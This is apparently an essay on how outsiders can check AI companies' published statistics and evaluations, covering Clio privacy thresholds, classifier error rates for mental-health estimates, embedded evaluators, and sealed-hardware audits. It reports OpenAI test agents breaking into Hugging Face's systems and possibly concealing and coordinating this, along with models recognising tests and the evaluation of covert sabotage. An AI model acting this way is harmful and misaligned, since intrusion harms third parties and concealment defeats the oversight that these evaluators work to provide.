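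Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model has instructions to omit private information when it summarises a conversation and again when it describes a cluster. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and another model then removes any description that still contains private details. The minimum number of conversations can vary, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from Clio, gives 50 as an example. With that minimum, a topic that made up less than 0.05% of a run of 100,000 conversations could not form a visible cluster.

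The first published results came from a million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, excluding business customers and API traffic. To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier than artificial ones, so Clio may be less accurate on them.

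Anthropic uses the same approach for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, with editions in January, March and June 2026. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) produced the new measures by asking Claude fixed questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. The March edition used conversations from 5 to 12 February (Anthropic, 2026).

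In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced such one-week samples with continuous sampling. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a one-week sample from mid-April would have greatly overstated how much people use Claude for tax advice. The June edition also added a classifier that sorts what Claude produces into more than 30 types. According to this classifier, 93% of conversations on Claude's chat and Cowork products resulted in an output, most often an explanation (17%) or a document (15%).

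The two companies' percentages are hard to compare. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier Anthropic study. They attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to Anthropic calculating its percentage from only those conversations that might involve a job task.

### What the companies published

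In October 2025, OpenAI released a third set of figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a mental-health crisis:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

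In the second row, the figure for users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users are counted in more than one row.

The announcement contains much less about methods than the usage study or the Clio paper:

| | ChatGPT usage study | Mental-health estimates | Clio and the Economic Index |
|---|---|---|---|
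| Classifier prompts | Published, except the one for satisfaction | Not in the announcement | Published for Clio and for work, coursework and personal use |
| Categories | Full list | Short descriptions | Full list of output types |
| Results | Shares and trends | The six percentages above | Aggregate data, monthly in the June edition |
| Accuracy check | Public conversations | No error rates in the announcement | Artificial conversations |
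| Worked public data | 100,000 labelled WildChat messages | None | Clio's results on WildChat and another public collection |
| Users' conversations | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

Chatterji and colleagues also offer their analysis code on request. Readers could use it to resolve small discrepancies, such as the one over sample size. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, mentions 1.5 million conversations, but the paper describes one sample of 1.1 million conversations and another of 1.58 million messages. The code alone is not enough to recompute the 73%, which also requires the messages.

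The companies have good reasons to withhold the messages, because people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and employers, and removing names does not make such conversations anonymous. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) had a language model predict users' personal traits from ChatGPT logs that contained no identifying details. Even totals can expose people if the group is small enough, so both companies set minimum group sizes. Tamkin and colleagues treat information about a village of 100 people or a business of 15 as private.

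They also acknowledge a commercial reason, since competitors could learn about a company's customers from usage data. Some access is still allowed inside the company, despite the privacy concerns. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and can trace results to individual accounts. A few authorised staff may then read conversations that the system flags.

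### Why small error rates matter for rare events

OpenAI warns that its mental-health estimates may "change materially" as its methods improve. It explains that a classifier for rare events has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. In the announcement, OpenAI does not give the rate of false alarms or missed cases, or say whether it corrected the percentages for them.

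An example with invented error rates shows how much this could matter. Suppose 0.15% of users really do show signs of suicidal planning. The classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users:

- 1,500 show real signs, and the classifier catches 1,350 of them.
- 998,500 do not, and the classifier wrongly flags about 999 of them.
- The total is 2,349, so the reported rate is about 0.235%.

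The reported rate is more than 1.5 times the true rate, and 43% of the flagged users were wrongly flagged. The same classifier would distort an estimate of a common behaviour much less. If the true rate were 50%, the reported rate would be 45.05%, and nearly all of the error would come from missed cases.

Readers of OpenAI's announcement have the opposite problem, because they know the reported rate and want the true one:

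true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

The table applies this to a reported rate of 0.15% and 800 million weekly users. The error rates are again invented.

| Real cases caught | False alarms among other users | True rate | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.056% | 445,000 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.156% | 1.2 million |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.280% | 2.2 million |

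The largest estimate is five times the smallest, although OpenAI would have published the same percentage in each case. With a false-alarm rate of 0.15%, the true number could even be zero, which is implausible for a user base this large, but the published figure alone does not rule it out. An article on the Australian Psychological Society's website, *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, multiplied OpenAI's percentages by 800 million and got 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. The multiplication is correct, but these estimates are much less certain than they look.

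False alarms can also build up when a company counts users instead of messages. ChatGPT users sent an average of about 26 messages a week in July 2025. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in 25,000, independently each time, it would wrongly flag about 0.1% of users every week. The heaviest users would be the most likely to be counted, whatever their state of mind.

To measure these errors, OpenAI would need people to label a large number of conversations. A random set of 149, like the one in the usage study, would contain on average 0.2 cases of something that occurs in 0.15% of conversations. OpenAI had clinicians rate more than 1,800 of its models' responses, and the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. But they were judging whether the responses were good, so these figures do not show how well the classifier detects users in distress.

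### Running the published prompts on other conversations

Outsiders can run OpenAI's published prompts on any conversations they can get. If they find a different percentage, the cause could be the users, the dates or the model's labels. Matching OpenAI's percentage would show conceptual reproducibility at best.

The largest such attempt uses donated ChatGPT conversations. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their full ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. A program on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. The researchers labelled the conversations with GPT-5-mini, using OpenAI's prompt for topics, a slightly modified version of OpenAI's prompt for intent, and Anthropic's prompt for distinguishing work, coursework and personal use.

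The mix of topics was close to OpenAI's worldwide figures, with slightly more writing and information seeking and less technical help. Both studies found that most use was not for work. Work made up 18.5% of conversations in India, compared with OpenAI's 27% worldwide. The participants did paid online piecework, many were students, and the two studies used different prompts to identify work, so the gap is not evidence against OpenAI's figure.

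The donated conversations also help settle a dispute about how often people use chatbots for therapy. An article based on posts in online forums named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, while OpenAI put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had an algorithm group the donated conversations without fixed categories. Self-reflection and emotional conversations made up 5.5% in Brazil and were not among the top 15 groups in the other three countries. This is closer to OpenAI's result than to the article's.

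Unlike OpenAI's researchers, they could read the conversations they were classifying. One of them labelled 194 conversations by hand without seeing the model's answers. Agreement between the hand labels and the model's was high for work, coursework and personal use (kappa 0.82) but lower for intent (0.55). The model was weakest on "expressing", where it found 78% of the real cases, but only 35% of the conversations it flagged belonged in that category.

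By early 2026, the model was labelling about a fifth of conversations as expressing. Correcting for the two error rates lowers this to about 9% (20% × 0.35 / 0.78). The correction is rough because the hand-labelled set was small and only one person labelled it, but it cuts the estimate by more than half. Chatterji and colleagues reported that 11% of messages were expressing, using a somewhat different definition and classifying single messages instead of whole conversations. The same correction therefore does not apply to their figure, but its size is a reason to want the error rates on OpenAI's own traffic.

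Roy Chowdhury and Garimella released their prompts and the label for each conversation, and promise academic researchers controlled access to the conversations, so others will be able to check their percentages directly. They also mention two earlier donation studies of users in Europe and the United States.

#### Public conversation logs

WildChat is easier to get but less representative of ChatGPT's users. Its conversations come from people who used ChatGPT for free through a separate website, without an account, and agreed to the release of their conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) used WildChat partly because its authors saw "reason to doubt" what the companies disclose, but it notes that heavy users dominate the dataset.

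*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applied OpenAI's prompts to WildChat's Australian conversations and compared the results with OpenAI Signals, the company's own usage data from 2026. The paper relied on OpenAI's validation instead of checking the labels independently. It advises treating the comparison as descriptive, because the two sources may differ in users, dates and methods.

Public logs need cleaning as well. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed private conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and, because it could not release that data, repeated the analysis on WildChat. It excluded 677,000 WildChat conversations that came from internet addresses probably shared by several people. It also excluded everything from September 2024 onwards, when automated requests had flooded the logs. These exclusions can change a percentage as much as OpenAI's can, but anyone can download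 WildChat and try different ones.

#### Surveys

Surveys can test whether a classifier's labels agree with what users say about themselves, but the company still has to link the answers to the conversations. OpenAI linked them for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which compared heavy users' survey answers with automated labels of their conversations.

Anthropic's June edition linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to a sample of their sessions with Claude. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but 4% of sessions involved management tasks. Anthropic classifies sessions by task, so a manager's request to fix a spreadsheet does not count as management. The 4% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of Claude's users who are managers. The 23% may not match that share either, because the survey's sample is not representative.

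None of these studies tests OpenAI's mental-health estimates. Donated conversations would be poorly suited to this, because a rate of 0.15% a week implies only about two cases among 1,252 active users, and people in crisis may be less willing to share their histories. A useful check would need far more conversations than outsiders have collected, or access to OpenAI's classifier and a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations.

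## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

When privacy prevents outsiders from recomputing a result, as with OpenAI's mental-health estimates, a few of them can instead inspect it under agreed terms. In 2026, AI companies let some outside evaluators work on their premises to do this. The companies still decided most of what these evaluators could examine and had a say in what they could publish.

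### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own.) OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders study the agents' behavior. Two of the investigators came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation and its findings.

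The inquiry covered seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had gone and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not look into related events before and after that period, which OpenAI had described separately.

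The investigators spent two days at OpenAI. The company then invited them back twice, because their draft reports had raised questions about the data:

| Visit | Purpose | Agent transcripts available |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | First investigation | About 285 |
| 5–6 August | Ask how OpenAI had built the datasets, and run more experiments | About 285 |
| 15–16 August | Repeat the work on a fuller dataset | About 1,300 |

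A transcript records one agent's actions and its raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working something out. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI supplied more data several times when they asked. OpenAI decided what data to load, as the hosts of the remote laboratories for citation data did.

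#### How the first sample could mislead

OpenAI had found the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way is useful for studying how agents broke in, but not for estimating how many did, because it would consist mostly of intruders. The investigators learned the search criteria during their second visit. For the third, OpenAI searched instead for any agent that had used the main message channel, whether or not it took part in the attack.

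Based on the new search, an estimated 58% of the agents that used the channel joined the attack (about 700 of roughly 1,200). But OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and if the denominator included even 20,000 of them, the share would fall to 3.5%. As with the citable items in an impact factor, readers need to know which agents are in the denominator to interpret the percentage.

To test whether the fuller dataset was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be as low as 97% even if they had traced all 100 messages, because if 3% of messages were missing from the dataset, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).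 Many transcripts also lacked small pieces, so the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the channel.

#### What the investigators could not rerun

The investigators could not query the main model in the incident, which was an internal one. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the breach and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody could test whether the model would behave the same way in the same situation. Outsiders had faced a similar problem with the preview version of o3.

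The investigators had to rely on OpenAI for several other facts. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no evidence to the contrary. It also explained why the period began on 26 June, but the agreement did not allow them to confirm the explanation. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them, but they could check their estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

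Even with access to the records, three people could read very little of them. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, enough to read just under three million tokens.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This created an unusual conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. The investigators said they could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis, although they noticed no case of this. They did find ordinary mistakes, including one analysis that missed a large amount of data and another that invented differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which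 may have made the anecdotes in the report too charitable.

The investigators checked what they could by hand but expected that other errors remained. They did not manage to repeat some of their earlier experiments on the full dataset, so parts of the report rest on the smaller one. A second team with the same transcripts could test these findings, but OpenAI has not made the transcripts public.

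#### What they could publish

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The two sides negotiated wording to describe the redactions. A statement at the front of the report says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. The brackets show readers which words are not the agents' own, although readers cannot check the paraphrases against the originals. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model, and the report marks where.

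The investigators accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. METR also disclosed that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that the investigators knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They wrote that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but stood by their substantive conclusions. Few evaluators disclose such pressure so openly. Because it affected the drafting, readers cannot treat the report's tone as evidence of how serious the incident was.

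### The September pledges

Earlier in 2026, several companies had already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose in the public report.

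Ordinary testing before a release gives evaluators much less time. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their users or developers, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a nearly finished model come too late, for three reasons:

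- Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release.
- The risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test, which makes its behaviour there a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

The last problem has already affected results. In Apollo Research's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less often than earlier models but mentioned much more often that it might be in a test, which made the evaluators less confident in the improvement. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The Hugging Face breach still illustrates the first point well, because it happened during internal testing and mainly involved a model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

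In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

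On 18 September, a group of evaluation organisations published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) welcomes statements by the heads of several AI companies and lists five conditions for credible evaluations:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the companies and keep full editorial control. No AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
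2. Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies may redact for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that does not depend on pleasing them.
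5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data can be an exception.

The exception for customers' data is reasonable, but it covers the data behind OpenAI's usage statistics. A company could meet all five conditions and still not let an evaluator read the conversations needed to check how often its mental-health classifier flags a conversation wrongly.

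Four days after the letter, OpenAI named four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. One principle is time to fix findings before they are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give software companies this time so that attackers cannot exploit a flaw before it is fixed. This delay is harder to justify for a finding about a misleading test score, since publishing it would not help an attacker.

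### The dispute over publication

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, more than their public statements suggested. The companies worried that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

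The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would reduce the risk of leaks, but staff may speak less candidly to evaluators with a colleague watching, and a ban on overlapping assignments would shrink the already small pool of people with the skills for this work. The ban would also make it harder for one team to compare two companies' practices directly.

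The companies have reason to worry about trade secrets, because an evaluator who reads training data, source code and model reasoning could learn methods that a competitor would pay for. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information that companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

This overlap could arise with a test score. Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's grader accepted 30 wrong answers out of 500, so the published score of 80% should have been 74%. To show this, the evaluator would have to publish some of the tasks, the model's answers and the grading rule. The developer could argue that the answers expose the model's reasoning and that the rule is part of its training method. If the answers and the rule were removed, readers would have to take the 74% on trust, as they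 had the 80%. The Rockefeller editors faced the same restriction with Thomson's citation data.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a different subject:

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports |
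| Goodfire | How OpenAI monitors and corrects training runs | Models' internal workings | Findings as the work goes on, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | Saved versions of the model, records of attempts in training and testing, and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
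| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot, which starts in early December and lasts six weeks, comes closest to checking a developer's evaluation results because it examines the tests themselves.

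#### Raw logs, exclusions and grading code

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff may read raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They may also run some of their own tools and tests on the models available to them, at least one of which is internal to OpenAI. They can therefore compare what a model did with how OpenAI recorded it, and see how the model performs on a test that OpenAI did not design.

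The review's weak point is how the tests are selected. Transluce will review "select" tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Suppose OpenAI had 20 internal tests for deception and shared eight. Transluce might find that all eight worked well, but it would learn little about the other 12. Bibliometric centres had an advantage similar to OpenAI's when they published scores for 12 of 147 research groups. Transluce will at least report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers should be able to see that the review has a gap.

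METR's agreement gives it more freedom within a single training run. OpenAI picked the run, but METR decides what to search for, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. A review of the test results alone could not reveal those failures.

Transluce's published terms do not mention grading code by name. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, lists source code and evaluation data among the resources that assessors may receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. An assessor who gets the grader and the model's saved answers can run the grader on those answers and recompute the score without using the model. This would be an easy and exact check on a published number, provided that the saved answers include the ones OpenAI left out. Testing whether the model would produce similar answers again also requires access to the model and the original harness.

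#### Redactions and attestation

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. The second category is broader than the reasons for removal the open letter would allow. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that a test missed deception in an unreleased model but worked on a released one, its public report could include only the result for the released model. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access and redactions.

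Under Apollo Research's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms treat conversations with employees differently from documents. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the same fact independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

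This rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or may describe a system that has since changed. But it also lets OpenAI block publication of the evidence that documents are least likely to contain. For example, an engineer might mention that the team ran a test five times and kept the best result. If nobody saved the other four runs, Apollo could not confirm this and would need OpenAI's agreement to publish it.

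#### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Several critics made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. They must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them.

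The open letter's conditions make it easier to see where the November terms fall short:

| Condition in the letter | Terms in November |
|---|---|
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Access to selected models, tests and records |
| Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Pre-approved staff for Apollo, and approval needed to quote them |
| Redaction for a few listed reasons | Redaction of "non-public information" for Transluce |
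| Public release of findings and evidence | No public results on internal-only models for Transluce |
| Unfiltered contact with the board | Complete findings go to a board committee for Transluce |
| Several organisations with different expertise | Four organisations |

OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak with other employees. Transluce says it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, although they have not settled the details.

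Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other safety researchers in October, so he is not a neutral observer. Mowshowitz was more favourable. He thought the terms fell short of Altman's commitment, but that OpenAI had chosen credible partners for useful work when nobody was forcing it to. His view seems fair, because a limited inspection can still discover that a test does not work, and the published terms let readers judge what the inspectors might have missed.

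More access also does not guarantee a better report, a distinction Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. The Hugging Face investigators had over a thousand transcripts but relied on an unreliable model to read them. A smaller but complete set of records, such as every attempt at one test, could support a firmer conclusion than thousands of transcripts chosen by the company.

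### Who pays the evaluators, and who hires them next?

The credibility of an inspection also depends on the inspectors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the members of the AI Evaluator Forum have close ties to the industry they want to oversee. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities, and evaluators. METR and Transluce refused payment from OpenAI, but this does not remove these ties.

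The forum has a standard called AEF-1, which includes a checklist for disclosing conflicts of interest. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compared it with the rules of scientific journals and medical societies and found several gaps:

- The checklist asks whether staff currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they did so recently or have a job offer. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months.
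- The standard bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so.
- It does not deal with the hope of future access, which can influence an evaluator who wants the company's next invitation.

The first gap has affected real evaluations. One member of a METR team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. Another evaluator could have complied without disclosing such talks.

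For the second gap, Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and is now assessing OpenAI. The investment does not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz has a different concern, that Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their training. If so, Goodfire's findings would carry less weight as an independent check, even if it does the work very well.

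The third gap has the strongest evidence, because the Hugging Face investigators described the pressure themselves. None of this proves that any evaluator reached a biased conclusion. People who understand how frontier models work have often worked for the companies that build them, so a rule excluding everyone with past ties would exclude much of the relevant expertise. Requiring a cooling-off period and full disclosure would exclude fewer experts. OpenAI's protocols for the November pilots include a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

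An evaluator's financial ties to an AI company matter much less when outsiders can recompute its results. Epoch AI has taken money from OpenAI, but anyone can repeat its GPQA-Diamond runs. Readers of an embedded evaluator's report usually can't repeat the work behind it. It would help if two organisations with different funders examined the same records, but OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different subject.

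### Levels of assurance

Readers also need a way to tell a three-day test from a long investigation, since companies can describe both as independent evaluation. Miles Brundage, who signed the open letter and heads an institute for AI auditing, proposed a scale for this with colleagues in 2026. Its four assurance levels rise as auditors get more access and have to take less on trust. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a system with limited access to non-public information, much like the outside testing companies already allow. Level 4 is continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors, and would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

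Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra would rank near the bottom of this scale. The Hugging Face inquiry went much deeper into the records, but it was also short and relied on OpenAI's statements about what the data contained. The November pilots last longer, but OpenAI still chooses much of the material. To reach the top level, auditors would need evidence that does not depend on the developer's statements, and computer hardware can supply some of it.

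### Running a test in sealed hardware

*Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper, proposes running AI tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or change. The processor can issue a signed statement of which program is running there. The method relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing a single character in a file produces a completely different hash.

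A test of a secret model on secret questions could work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test program, which includes the harness, the grader and the rules for errors and refusals. Both read the code and calculate its hash.
2. The computer loads the program into the sealed environment, and the processor calculates the hash of what it has loaded.
3. The processor signs a statement containing this hash, using a key that its manufacturer built into the chip. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with their own. If someone has altered the program, the hashes differ and they stop.
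4. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with the questions. Only the sealed program can decrypt them.
5. The program calculates hashes of the model and the questions, runs the test and grades the answers.
6. It releases the score together with the three hashes, for the program, the model and the questions. The signature covers all of them, so nobody can change the score afterwards.
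7. The environment erases the model and the questions. Anyone can check the signed result later, even if the developer has withdrawn the model.

The developer never sees the questions, and the evaluator never gets the model. The ARC Prize Foundation could have used this arrangement to test Claude Fable 5 without letting Anthropic keep the foundation's private questions. It would also have clarified the dispute over o3 on FrontierMath. If OpenAI had certified its December test and later run the released model in the same kind of environment, the two models' hashes would have differed, showing readers at once that customers were getting a different model.

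The researchers built a prototype and ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. That shows the approach can work, but Llama's weights were already public, so no company had to trust the system with secret weights. Frontier models are harder to test this way because they run on many processors at once, and the sealed environment would have to cover all of them and their connections. Tests that need the live internet are harder still, because the agent's requests would leave the sealed environment and could reveal the questions.

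#### What the signature leaves unproved

The signed result certifies that a particular program gave a particular score to a particular model, but not that the questions were good. If the SWE-bench Verified tasks had run in sealed hardware, the tests that rejected correct solutions would still have rejected them, and the signature would have been valid. A signature also would not have revealed that the harness that gave gpt-oss-120b a score of 26% suited the model badly, even though anyone could read the harness's code.

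A developer could also run a certified test many times and publish only the best result. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its score in a single run will typically be within about five points of 60%, but the best of ten runs will average between 67% and 68%. Each of the ten signed results would be genuine. To prevent this, the program could number the runs and record every one in a public log before releasing any scores.

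The hardware also cannot verify where its input came from. OpenAI could, in principle, load a week of ChatGPT conversations into a sealed environment, run its mental-health classifier there and publish a signed percentage without anyone reading a message. This would show that the classifier produced 0.15% from those conversations. It would not show whether the company had left any out before loading them, or how many of the flagged users were false alarms.

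Finally, everyone has to trust the manufacturer's key and the chip's design. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from earlier generations of such hardware, usually with physical access to the machine, which a developer hosting the test has. An evaluator could ask to use a computer in a neutral data centre, but the developer would then have to send its most valuable model to a building it does not control.

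## Reporting standards in both fields and how far they are followed

Few outsiders will work inside an AI company, and frontier models are hard to test in sealed hardware. An easier remedy is for anyone who publishes a result to document how they produced it. Bibliometrics has had standards for this since the 2010s, and AI researchers have proposed several since 2025. According to surveys in both fields, authors often leave out the data or settings an outsider would need to repeat the work.

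### DORA and the Leiden Manifesto

A group of journal editors and publishers drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) in December 2012. Its best-known recommendation is that funders and universities stop judging scientists by the impact factors of the journals they publish in. It also calls on companies that supply citation indicators to release the data and methods behind them, and to license the data for unrestricted reuse where possible. Editors at Rockefeller University Press had asked Thomson Scientific for much the same in 2007. Outsiders still have to pay for the citation records.

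Five researchers published the Leiden Manifesto in *Nature* in 2015, with ten principles for using indicators in research evaluation. Two of these bear directly on reproducibility:

- Principle 4 is to keep data collection and analysis open, transparent and simple. Evaluators should set clear rules for building their database in advance. The authors mention the crown indicator as an example, because public debate about its formula led CWTS to change it.
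- Principle 5 is to let the people under evaluation verify the data and analysis. Researchers should be able to check that an evaluation has identified their papers correctly. Whoever runs the evaluation should make sure the data are accurate, through such checks or an outside audit.

A good description of the method largely meets the Leiden Manifesto's fourth principle, which calls for open and transparent data collection and analysis. The fifth principle, that those evaluated should be able to verify the data and analysis, requires access to individual records. Three CWTS researchers co-wrote the manifesto, but CWTS could not show universities the papers behind their scores until the Open Edition of its Leiden Ranking in 2024.

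### What bibliometric papers disclose

*Toward Responsible Scientometrics* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends that authors name the database and the parts of it they used, and give the exact query, the period covered and the search date. A reader who follows the description should get approximately the same records.

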